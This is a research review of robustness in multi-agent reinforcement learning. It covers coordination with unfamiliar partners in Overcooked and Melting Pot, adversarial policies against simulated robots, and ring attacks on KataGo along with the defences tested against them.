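A bigger population does not guarantee that the agent learns to adapt. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters. Bob either guesses the number, scoring 1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or skips the round and scores 0. He then sees the answer. There are 24 ways to match letters to numbers, and each Alice sticks to one.

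If all 24 codes are equally likely, a Bob with no memory should always skip, because his guesses would be right only a quarter of the time. A Bob who remembers the answers can work out the code after seeing three different letters and earn about 13 points. But this is harder to learn than playing safe. When Ni and colleagues enlarged the population of Alices, a single Bob trained with all of them settled on a fixed compromise. Several specialist Bobs, with a separate network to choose between them, did better.

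### Searching for a sensible partner that causes failure

Average scores over a sample of partners can miss the worst cases. In competitive games, researchers find them by training an adversary to minimise the score of the policy under test. In cooperative games this usually fails, for a reason that two cooks in a narrow kitchen can illustrate:

| Policy under test | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise | Partner blocks the way |
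|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Anticlockwise | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In Overcooked, an adversary that minimises the score will always block its partner's way. Minimising an opponent's score is good play in a competitive game, but Overcooked players share a score, so the adversary also ruins its own. No policy can overcome the blocking, so testing with this adversary reveals no particular weakness and training with it teaches a policy nothing.

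*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to rational partners, whose policy is a best response to at least one possible co-player. Going anticlockwise is rational because it is the best response to a partner who also goes anticlockwise. Blocking is ruled out because it is never a best response in this game. Against a policy that always goes clockwise, the adversary now chooses anticlockwise, which the policy can learn from. By choosing each direction half the time, the policy can secure an average of 0.5 with any rational partner.

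Checking every candidate partner against this definition would be impractical in a real game. Rational Policy Gradient therefore gives the adversary a separate training partner, called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to score well with the manipulator, while the manipulator learns to behave in ways that teach the adversary habits that clash with the policy under test. The method trains the manipulator by calculating how a change in its behaviour would alter the adversary's next learning step. After training, the method discards the manipulator and pairs the adversary with the policy under test.

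In Cramped Room, a self-play policy scored 240 with its usual partner but 4.6 with the partner found by the search, a relative loss of 98%. The policy relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, but the new partner went anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way.

Typical new partners lower scores much less in this kitchen. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average score there fell 26%, from 253 to 187, when separately trained self-play agents were paired with each other. The training setups differed, but the contrast suggests that a policy can have a respectable average score and still fail almost completely with some sensible partners.

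Lauffer and colleagues also compared attacks in a game where two agents must collect coins of the same colour without seeing each other. The unrestricted adversary reduced every policy's score to zero by collecting nothing, so its results did not separate robust policies from fragile ones. A rational adversary, which searched for partners with whom some other agent could succeed, reduced a self-play policy's score from 0.98 to 0.16. It reduced the score of a policy trained with a version of Rational Policy Gradient only from 0.93 to 0.84. A simpler rational attack lowered the self-play policy's score only to 0.96, so withstanding one attack is limited evidence that a policy is robust.

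The definition of a rational partner does not alone exclude all sabotage in Overcooked. If a co-player permanently blocks the only supply of plates, nobody can deliver a soup, so every policy, including sabotage, is a best response to that co-player. The adversaries in these experiments did not resort to sabotage.

Sabotage can also distort the search for diverse training partners. Methods such as CoMeDi reward agents for scoring well with their own partner and badly with others, because that gap should indicate different conventions. In Cramped Room, CoMeDi agents scored 220 with their own partners and 2 with others. Lauffer and colleagues watched these agents play and found that they stood in front of the plates when paired with an unfamiliar partner. The researchers' own version of this kind of training scored 240 with both familiar and unfamiliar partners. Cramped Room therefore seems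 to require hardly any agreed convention, and the self-play policy that scored 4.6 failed because it was rigid.

### Hidden recipes and unfamiliar kitchens

In the original game, both cooks can see everything. OvercookedV2, a 2025 version, limits each cook's view and can give the two different information. Benintendi and colleagues tested agents in one of its kitchens, where only one cook knows the recipe and the other has to infer it from the ingredients the first one carries.

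Independent PPO agents scored 167.6 with their training partners and 104.2 with separately trained ones, a loss of 38%. Other-play, which relabelled the ingredients, scored 116.8 in cross-play, and the method that shared the partner's attention scored 132.2. The original OvercookedV2 study reported only 47 for other-play. Benintendi and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the format of the observations. The original agents saw their surroundings on a map of the whole kitchen and developed conventions tied to fixed positions on it. Centring the view on the agent removed those positions and raised the score far more than other-play did. Designers can easily overlook a source of private conventions like this one.

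A different layout is a harder test. Carroll and colleagues trained separate agents for each kitchen, but suggested that a single agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of cooperating. An agent that always trains in the same ring-shaped kitchen can memorise "go clockwise", but a new kitchen may not have a ring.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers on cooperation with new partners in Overcooked, almost all of which use the same kitchen for training and testing. One exception is the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, a benchmark that combines new partners with unknown kitchens. Another is a 2025 study of cross-environment cooperation by Jha and colleagues, who trained a self-play agent across many computer-generated kitchens. Zhang and colleagues report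 that the agent cooperated better with unfamiliar people and performed better in unfamiliar kitchens, even though it had practised only with itself. Jha and colleagues also tried varying partners and kitchens together, but did not get good results with standard networks.

Zhang and colleagues varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained a population of self-play agents across different kitchens, saved early, middle and late versions, and used these as partners to train a new agent, again across different kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, and to do this well it had to anticipate what its partner would do.

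They first tested the idea on a grid where two agents have to meet at one of two goals. Agents trained in one layout failed when the goals moved, even if they had trained with many partners. A self-play agent trained across layouts coped with moved goals, but did worse with an unfamiliar partner. When the layout and partner were both new, it scored about half as much as the agent trained with varied partners and layouts. Varying the layout does not teach agents which of two equally good goals to choose, so each training run can still develop its own habit, as in the lever game.

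The results in Overcooked were similar. In 100 unfamiliar kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen failed, and the combined method beat cross-environment self-play. In a study with 73 people in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the combined method scored significantly higher than all five alternatives, including fictitious co-play and CoMeDi. Both kitchens were new to it, while most of the alternatives had trained in them. People rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

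### Which kind of variety helps more?

Kang and colleagues compared the methods in four of the standard kitchens. The table gives average scores. The new partners came from separate runs of the same training method.

| Kitchen | Self-play, own partner | Self-play, new partner | Fictitious co-play, new partner | Cross-environment self-play, new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 227 | 219 |
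| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 166 | 175 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 107 | 52 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 140 | 81 |

Training with varied partners and training in varied kitchens both improved on plain self-play in every kitchen. Varied partners were clearly better in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination, and the differences in the other two kitchens were small. The fictitious co-play agents, which trained with varied partners, had the advantage of training for the kitchen they were tested in, but they trained for 30 million steps. The cross-environment agents trained for three billion steps, spread over many kitchens.

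Varying the partners seems to help more than varying the kitchens when the kitchen is known in advance, but it is of little use in a new kitchen if the agent has trained on only one layout. Zhang and colleagues' study supports varying both, although it doesn't show exactly how much each contributes, because removing the prediction task also lowered cross-play scores. Greater variety among the partners is unlikely to explain the result, since the partners' choices in the same situations differed by an average of 0.299 in the study's own population, compared with 0.309 for fictitious co-play and 0.429 for CoMeDi.

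The two kinds of variety also overlap. Kang and colleagues propose a method that penalizes training partners for approaching randomly chosen states, such as standing in a particular part of the kitchen. The partners learn to work around these states as if something blocked them, while the main agent plays by the normal rules. The method's cross-play scores were 256, 316, 168 and 160 in the order of the table, higher than the other two methods' scores in every kitchen. It also scored highest in all five standard kitchens in a study with 40 people. Part of its lead may come from tuning, because Kang and colleagues chose its settings separately for each environment. They did not test it in unfamiliar kitchens.

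### A drone team that kept its score

Self-play agents don't always fail with new teammates. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) trained simulated teams of two observers, which spot moving targets, and two drones, which chase them. Each agent learned independently with its own copy of PPO. The average reward was 125 with the training teammates and 129 when an agent trained with a different algorithm replaced one team member. A more elaborate method, which rotated teammates during training, averaged 153 and 175 in the same two tests, but the difference from independent PPO was not statistically significant.

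LeRoy and Kolb suggest that independent learners avoid private conventions because their teammates keep changing during training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the self-play agents in Kang and colleagues' table also learned with independent PPO and lost up to 95% of their score. The drone task may depend less on conventions. A drone can chase a visible target without knowing how the observer decided where to fly, and three of the four team members stayed the same.

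The rewards also varied widely, with standard deviations of 142 and 154. If each average came from 100 episodes, for example, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 21 points, so a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed. A drop as large as the one in Forced Coordination, from 200 to 10, would still have been obvious.

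## Melting Pot: familiar worlds with unfamiliar populations

The two cooks in Overcooked share a score, so neither gains by taking advantage of the other. Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, covers groups of two to sixteen agents whose interests may align, conflict or partly overlap. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and competitors' cars or will soon make up most of the traffic. Its cars have to drive well in both cases.

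### How a scenario works

Leibo and colleagues call the physical part of a game the substrate. It includes the map, the objects and the rules for how things move. A test has four steps:

1. Researchers train a group of agents, the focal population, in the substrate. They may use any method and as much practice as they like.
2. The test's designers train another group, the background population, which the focal agents never meet in training.
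3. The designers combine the substrate with the background population to make a scenario, and draw focal agents to fill the remaining places.
4. The agents play with frozen weights, and the tester records their rewards.

The physics stay the same, so this is a zero-shot test of co-player shift. The main score is the focal per-capita return, the average return of the focal agents:

(1/m) Σ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

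Here Rᵢ is the return of player i, cᵢ is 1 for a focal agent and 0 for a background agent, and m is the number of focal agents. If three focal agents collect 10, 20 and 60 apples, the score is 30, no matter how many the background agents collect.

Scenarios differ in how they mix the two populations:

- In resident mode, focal agents are the majority. This usually tests whether their cooperation survives a few strangers.
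- In visitor mode, background agents are the majority, and the newcomers may have to pick up local customs.
- In universalisation mode, the tester draws one focal policy and gives it to every player. There are no strangers, so developers could practise for this during training, but it helps to diagnose failures.

The tester draws each focal agent independently, so the same policy can fill several places. Suppose seven agents have trained together in a game about picking apples and cleaning a river, and two always clean while five always pick. Every training episode includes each agent once, so there are always two cleaners. If a tester fills all seven places with independent draws, there is only a 32% chance of exactly two cleaners and a 9% chance of none. In universalisation mode, either everybody cleans or nobody does. Leibo and colleagues deliberately penalise fixed division of labour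 because they want agents that can take on whichever role the group needs.

### Building background agents from events

Leibo and colleagues compare making a new single-agent test to designing a new computer game. In a multi-agent game, changing the other players' behaviour creates a new task, so designers can keep the substrate and train new players, called bots.

The substrate records events such as eating an apple or "zapping" another player with a beam. Designers reward a bot for the events they want to see. In the river game, a bot rewarded for cleaning becomes an altruist that rarely eats. For more complicated behaviour, the designers train one network to carry out several behaviours on command and write a short script that switches between them. One such bot cleans the river only while others are cleaning. The designers then watch each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and reject those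 that don't behave as intended.

This is much easier than the focal agents' own task, because focal agents learn only from pixels and the game's ordinary reward. It works even for behaviour that nobody knows how to teach in general. In one substrate, two agents must guard the two entrances to a room of apples and trust each other not to strip the trees. Leibo and colleagues couldn't train agents to trust, so they penalised bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each bot then guarded one entrance and picked apples only on its own side, which made it a reliable partner for any agent that could trust it.

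### Selfish and reward-sharing agents

The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and over 80 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms: A3C, a well-established general method; V-MPO, a newer one; and OPRE, which learns a set of high-level responses to other agents' behaviour. They trained a selfish version of each, in which every agent maximised its own return, and a reward-sharing version, in which agents maximised the group's average return. They did not train the reward-sharing version for purely competitive games, where the average is always zero. In each substrate they trained one agent for each player position, for a billion steps per agent.

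Melting Pot scaled the scores in each scenario so that the worst agent got 0 and the best got 1. The worst was often an agent that acted at random, and the best was often an "exploiter", which was an A3C agent trained directly on the test scenario.

V-MPO had the highest average score, mainly because of its results in competitive games. Reward-sharing agents did worse overall than selfish ones. One of the clearest cases was Stag Hunt, in which eight players collect tokens that stand for stag or hare. When one player zaps another, the game compares their tokens and pays each of them according to this table:

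| Own choice | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 2 | 2 |

A player with a mixture of tokens plays a mixture of the two choices. For example, a player with three stag tokens and one hare token earns 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 against a pure hare hunter. Hunting stag earns more than hunting hare only if more than half of the partner's tokens are stag tokens. The player with the lower payoff also sits out for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps, so a stag hunter among hare hunters earns nothing and loses time.

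The next table gives the average returns of OPRE agents in Stag Hunt and Clean Up. In Clean Up, seven players each earn a point for every apple they eat, but apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty, and whoever cleans it has to leave the orchard.

| Game and co-players | Selfish OPRE | Reward-sharing OPRE | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, training partners | 29.5 | 41.6 | – |
| Stag Hunt, seven stag hunters | 34.1 | 16.4 | 65.9 |
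| Stag Hunt, seven hare hunters | 26.4 | 2.4 | 54.4 |
| Clean Up, training partners | 0.0 | 72.8 | – |
| Clean Up, four bots that clean | 330.6 | 290.7 | 722.6 |
| Clean Up, three bots that never clean | 0.0 | 18.7 | 0.0 |

Among hare hunters, reward-sharing agents earned 94% less than in training, barely more than the 1.3 earned by random play. Selfish agents earned 11% less than in training. On the scale from 0 to 1, the reward-sharing agents scored 0.02 and the selfish agents 0.47. Leibo and colleagues explain that reward-sharing agents learned only how to cooperate, because everyone they met in training was also cooperating, and this let defectors exploit them.

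This can't be the whole explanation, because reward-sharing agents also did badly among stag hunters, who were willing to cooperate. The rule for ties may have contributed. When two players earn the same payoff, the one who fired stays in the game and the other sits out. A selfish agent gains by firing first, but under reward sharing it makes no difference which of the two stays. An agent trained that way could lose a lot of playing time to bots that fire first. The same pattern appears in a similar game based on the prisoner's dilemma, where reward-sharing OPRE agents earned 22.8 in training, 11.9 when two unfamiliar cooperators joined six of them, and 6.6 when the two newcomers were defectors.

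In Clean Up, selfish agents never learned to keep the river clean and earned nothing in training. Only reward-sharing agents learned to do significantly better than random play. But when four bots did the cleaning, selfish OPRE agents collected more apples than reward-sharing ones. An agent can score high in that scenario just by eating the apples that the bots' cleaning makes possible. Reward sharing thus helps when a group has to maintain a shared resource, and can hurt when an agent has to look after itself. Leibo and colleagues conclude that good agents will need to adjust the balance between selfishness and reward sharing to the situation.

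Division of labour caused the largest drop for selfish OPRE agents. In the game Metabolic Cycles, players carry molecules to keep two chains of chemical reactions going. The agents earned 237.9 in training and between 138.6 and 177.6 with various bots, a loss of 25 to 42%. In universalisation mode they earned 1.5, a loss of more than 99%. Some agents had specialised in one part of the work and relied on others to do the rest.

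### A larger suite and more varied practice

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles, with different observations and actions.

Fictitious co-play prepared Overcooked agents for strangers by training them with a varied set of frozen partners. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *RPM*, instead had agents learn from games between policies saved earlier in their own training. RPM stands for ranked policy memory, and works as follows:

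1. After each update, save the agents' policies and file them by the return they earned in training.
2. At the start of some episodes, draw a return level at random for each player, then draw a saved policy from that level.
3. Let these policies play together, and train the current agents on the resulting data.
4. File the updated policies and repeat.

Ranking matters because training produces many poor policies. In Stag Hunt, the memory ended up with more than 600 policies at the low levels. Drawing at random from the whole memory would therefore select mostly poor policies, whereas drawing a level first gives skilled policies an equal chance. In a game where players must settle on the same colour, RPM scored 0.76 with ranking and 0.22 without it. The difference was small in the prisoner's dilemma game, where RPM scored 10.56 with ranking and 9.78 without it. Grouping the returns into very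 wide levels in that game lowered the score to 4.24, worse than no ranking. Qiu and colleagues say finding the right width takes several attempts.

Across six scenarios, one from each of six substrates, RPM's return was on average about 402% higher than that of MAPPO, a version of PPO for groups of agents. An average like this can depend heavily on games where the baseline earns almost nothing, since a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 is a gain of 400%. The Stag Hunt scenario used seven stag hunters, so it didn't test whether RPM can cope with the hare hunters who defeated the reward-sharing agents.

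### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public competition in four substrates: Clean Up, the prisoner's dilemma game, a game about planting berries and one about claiming territory. Entrants could study 22 scenarios and their bots. In the final, 23 teams faced 51 new scenarios. Eight teams scored above 1 on a scale where 0 was the worst earlier baseline and 1 the best.

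The winning team used no reinforcement learning and instead wrote a separate set of rules for each game, which the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes. In Clean Up, the team's agents lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water became cleaners and the others picked apples. This avoids the problem with independent draws, because an agent's role depends on where it stands, not on which policy it has. The cleaners left to eat once they had seen enough other players in the water.

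In the territory game, each agent began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots, and treated any neighbour that didn't perform the same sequence as a stranger. The agents then tried to zap strangers, which in this game can remove them for the rest of the episode, and took over their land. One of the contest videos shows two focal agents removing the only background agent and then sharing the territory.

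This was good play under the contest's rules, since only focal agents' rewards counted. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often left the background agents with poor returns, and that this was worse for hand-written rules than for learned policies. The measure can also hide benefits. In the original experiments, background agents did better on average alongside reward-sharing agents than alongside selfish ones, but this didn't count towards the reward-sharing agents' scores. Agapiou and colleagues keep the focal return as the main measure because alternatives fail in some games. For example, the total reward of all players is always zero in a purely competitive game.

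The two top teams also did very well in a few substrates and very badly in others. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams substrate by substrate, and that the final scenarios may have been too similar to the public ones.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results. They estimated each entry's abilities from the scenarios in which it did well, using labels for the kinds of cooperation that each scenario requires. Top entries were more likely to score highly where no cooperation was necessary, and some lower-ranked entries appeared to cooperate better. The estimates depend on the labels, which Tešić and colleagues say need improvement. But the estimates fit the organisers' observations, and together they suggest that a high contest score is weak evidence of an ability to cooperate with strangers.

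### Scores since the contest

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports one of the largest gains since then. Its method makes an agent more likely to help another player if its results with that player have been good so far, and to hurt that player if they have been bad. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this produces something close to tit-for-tat. In the paper's bargaining game, PPO agents trained with shared rewards did well with each other but never retaliated when ordinary PPO agents exploited them. Agents trained with the new method also cooperated with each other, but a player that always defected couldn't exploit them.

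The Melting Pot test was Commons Harvest, in which apples stop growing back if players strip a patch bare. Five copies of the agent played with two greedy bots. On a scale where random play gets 0 and an exploiter gets 1, the new agent averaged 1.63, and no other agent averaged more than 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run would probably score lower. A score above 1 is less surprising than it sounds, because exploiters are selfish and do badly where restraint is rewarded. In one scenario of the 2021 version of this game, a reward-sharing V-MPO agent had already earned 24.5, compared with the exploiter's 16.1.

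Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, tried a large language model that had no training in the games. It writes down guesses about another player's strategy, uses each guess to predict that player's next choice, and updates the guess's value V by

V ← V + 0.3(r − V)

where r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The agent relies on a guess once its value reaches 0.7. Starting from zero, this takes four correct predictions in a row. In 30 scenarios from four substrates, the agent beat the reinforcement-learning baselines in three substrates, although some of those had trained for a billion steps. But it received a text description of the map and used a ready-made route planner, while Melting Pot's standard agents had to learn from pixels. Its advantage therefore can't be due only to better adaptation to strangers.

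For 2025 and 2026 there is no single best score, because papers use the suite in different ways. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) reports 100% for its own method in Clean Up and 86.2% for MAPPO. Each game's scale runs from the worst method in the comparison to the best, and the figures appear to come from the end of training, not from tests with hidden populations. *CoDreamer* (2024) uses only the substrates and explicitly excludes the test scenarios. Neither result shows how an agent would perform with unfamiliar partners. Some of the work has moved to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a successor contest that again tests cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

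### What the scores depend on

The background agents are trained policies, and their behavior depends on what a designer thought to reward. People may behave in ways that none of these agents do. The background agents also don't adapt their strategy to a particular agent's weaknesses, so an agent that scores well could still lose to an opponent trained to defeat it.

In visitor mode, the bots can also produce most of an agent's reward. Melting Pot has its own version of Overcooked in which players can't cross the counter, and none of the tested algorithms learned to serve anything there in training. Yet an agent that moved at random earned 198.6 when it joined three competent bots. A3C earned 211.7 and V-MPO only 125.0, perhaps because it got in the way. V-MPO was the worst agent in this scenario, so its score is set to 0, and random play scores about 0.5. An average over many scenarios therefore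 depends on how many of them give random play such a high reward, and on which other agents are compared.

Finally, the physical environment is the same in training and testing. A policy trained in Clean Up is tested with the river and orchard in the same places, and could fail if they were moved. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) departs from this protocol by training agents in five Melting Pot games and testing them in a sixth. This test is harder, but when an agent fails it, readers can't tell from the score alone whether the new game or the new players caused the failure.

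## Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Littman's Q-learning soccer players lost every game to challengers trained to beat them. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tried the same kind of attack on simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies*. The attacked policies, called victims, lost to opponents that played the game very badly.

### An opponent that never stands up

Other researchers had earlier trained the victims by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. In one of the games, You Shall Not Pass, a two-legged runner tries to cross a finish line while a two-legged blocker tries to stop it. Each robot senses its own body and the positions of the other's joints. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. Earlier attacks on such policies had mostly altered the victim's inputs directly,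 but this attacker could only move its own body.

The new blocker beat the runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker trained by self-play. The new blocker dropped to the ground in a contorted pose and never stood up, and the runner fell over without any contact.

To test whether the pose was responsible, the researchers replaced the blocker's real position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. They changed nothing else.

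| Runner | Lost to ordinary blocker | Lost to trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Blocker hidden | 78% | 1% |

The runner does worse when it can't see an ordinary blocker, but it becomes almost unbeatable when it can't see the attacker. The attacker must therefore be winning through what the runner observes, rather than by getting in its way. Strictly, this is a co-player shift, because the same state still produces the same observation. But the new co-player changes which observations the runner receives, and that is enough to make it fall.

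The victims' networks also responded differently to attackers than to normal opponents. Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 internal values from each network during play, fitted a statistical model to the values recorded with one normal opponent, and calculated how probable the values recorded with other opponents were under that model. The values were least probable with the attackers. With unfamiliar normal opponents, they were usually almost as probable as with the familiar one, except in a sumo game between two-legged robots.

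Unusual values alone don't mean that a policy will fail. An opponent that moved at random produced values nearly as improbable as the attacker's, yet it won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, as did an opponent that didn't move at all. Both did much better in a penalty shootout, winning up to half the games against some victims. In You Shall Not Pass, the runner could cope with most strange opponents, but training produced one that could beat it.

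The attack was less reliable in sumo, where a robot that falls loses immediately. The attacker knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. It did even worse when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues point out that the attacker controls only 15 of the victim's inputs in the four-legged version, instead of 24. A four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple.

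Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate to around 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents reduced this loss, though the ordinary blocker still won about ten percentage points more often than before. The researchers then trained new attackers against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the original attacker had. They won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, so the retraining may have removed the weakness to odd poses but left a weakness to physical contact.

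### Exploitability

The usual measure of this kind of weakness is exploitability, which is what the best possible attacker gains over the result of perfect play by both sides:

exploitability(π) = max u(π′, π) − v

Here u(π′, π) is the expected payoff of an attacker π′ against the policy π, the maximum runs over all attackers, and v is the attacker's payoff when both sides play perfectly.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. An attacker who always plays paper wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. An attacker who tried only rock would win as often as they lost and might conclude that the player had no weakness.

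In a large game nobody can check every possible attacker, so testing a policy against a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on its exploitability. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and the players take each side equally often, the game's value v is 0.5. If an attacker wins 97% of games against a policy, that policy's exploitability is then at least 0.97 − 0.5 = 0.47.

### How KataGo picks a move

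The robots were not especially skilled, so a stronger policy might not have had this weakness. Go is a good way to test this. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points, each trying to surround more territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it.

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, is a freely available program that plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search:

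1. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.
2. The search builds a tree of possible continuations. On each visit, it follows moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried, until it reaches a new position.
3. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there.
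4. After a set number of visits, KataGo plays the move that the search favours.

KataGo learns by playing itself. Its network trains to predict the eventual winner and the moves that its search preferred. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to imitate.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) estimates that without search, the best network of 2022 was about as strong as a top-100 European player, and that with 4,096 visits per move, it was much stronger than the best humans.

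### The circular group

Wang and colleagues trained attackers against frozen KataGo networks. The attackers used the same kind of search as KataGo, except that the search used the victim's network to pick moves on the victim's turns. This requires the ability to run the network, but not to inspect its weights. The attackers started from random play and trained against increasingly strong versions of the victim.

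The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules KataGo was set to use. One could dismiss these wins as a technicality, and the attacker lost all 1,000 of its games when KataGo was banned from making such passes.

The researchers then trained a second attacker against a KataGo with this ban. It won 95.7% of games against that version at 4,096 visits, and 97.3% against the original network without the ban. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. Amateurs can beat this attacker, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals.

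The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group around a small group of the attacker's stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe. For most of the game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the whole ring. A human amateur would capture the small group inside before the ring was lost.

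One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits.

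The trained attacker did much worse against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search still used KataGo's network to predict their moves, so these figures probably understate how vulnerable the two programs are. Human players have since used ring attacks to beat both.

### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, started from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the resulting networks and two defences of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

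After KataGo had trained for a year on positions from the original attack, that attacker's win rate against it was 0%. Tseng and colleagues retrained an attacker against the new network, and it won about 91% of games with a slightly different ring of stones. A second attacker exploited a mistake unrelated to rings. KataGo would give away two stones, apparently to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal. Wu then added positions from both attacks to the training, and both attackers lost nearly all their games against the May 2024 network. A third attacker, retrained against this network, beat it with a larger ring.

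Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training a defender against the latest attacker and an attacker against the latest defender. The final defender beat all the attackers from its training. They then trained a new attacker from an early version that had not yet learned to use rings and had never played the intermediate defenders. It discovered another ring attack and won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits, using less than 5% as much computing power as the whole defence. The defence also seems to have weakened ordinary play, because the undefended network of 2022 won 66% of its games against the final defender when both used 4,096 visits.

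KataGo's network was convolutional, so it built up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 search visits per move, but a retrained ring attacker won 78% of games against it when it used twice as many.

### What more search changes

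The table gives the attackers' win rates at different search settings for the victim. The attackers always used 600 visits.

| Victim | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original ring attacker | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone attacker | 91% | – | – |
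| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger-ring attacker | – | 75% | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Last attacker of the nine rounds | – | 59% | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 81% | 4% | – |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attacker | – | – | 78% |

The 81% result depends heavily on the search setting. With eight times as much search, the same defender lost only 4% of games to the fresh attacker. But at 65,536 visits it still lost 42% of games to the last attacker of the nine rounds, so the 4% loss rate doesn't show that it was safe.

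Extra search helped the undefended network even less. Wang and colleagues gave it ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, and it still lost 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

Search helps only if it reaches a position that the network evaluates correctly. When the network rates a ring of stones as safe until just before its capture, the search may have to look ahead almost to the capture. The damage from the two-stone mistake comes within a few moves, which may be why more search weakened that attack more than the ring attack.

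Search seems to help more in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game with hidden hands that Rubin (2026) studied in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*. The champion program, ByteRL, plays directly from its network without searching, and an attacker trained against it won 90.1% of games. Rubin's own agents sample possible hidden cards and search for a good turn against them. The attacker won 61.9% of games against an agent that sampled 16 possibilities and 69.3% against one that sampled 64. In ordinary games against ByteRL, similar agents won 50.5% and 56.6%, so programs of nearly equal strength can differ greatly in how easily they are exploited.

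Search may not account for the whole difference, because Rubin's agents used a different network from ByteRL's. He reports no attack on that network playing without search. The defenders also knew which cards were in the opponent's deck, though not which were in its hand.

### Why the rings work

Convolution was an obvious possible cause of these losses. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that convolutional networks may struggle with circular patterns larger than the area they process at once. Wu had suggested that KataGo learned a local method for judging whether a group will survive, and that this method fails for large groups. The transformer result suggests that convolution is not the only cause. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards, and the original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, despite never having played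 it before.

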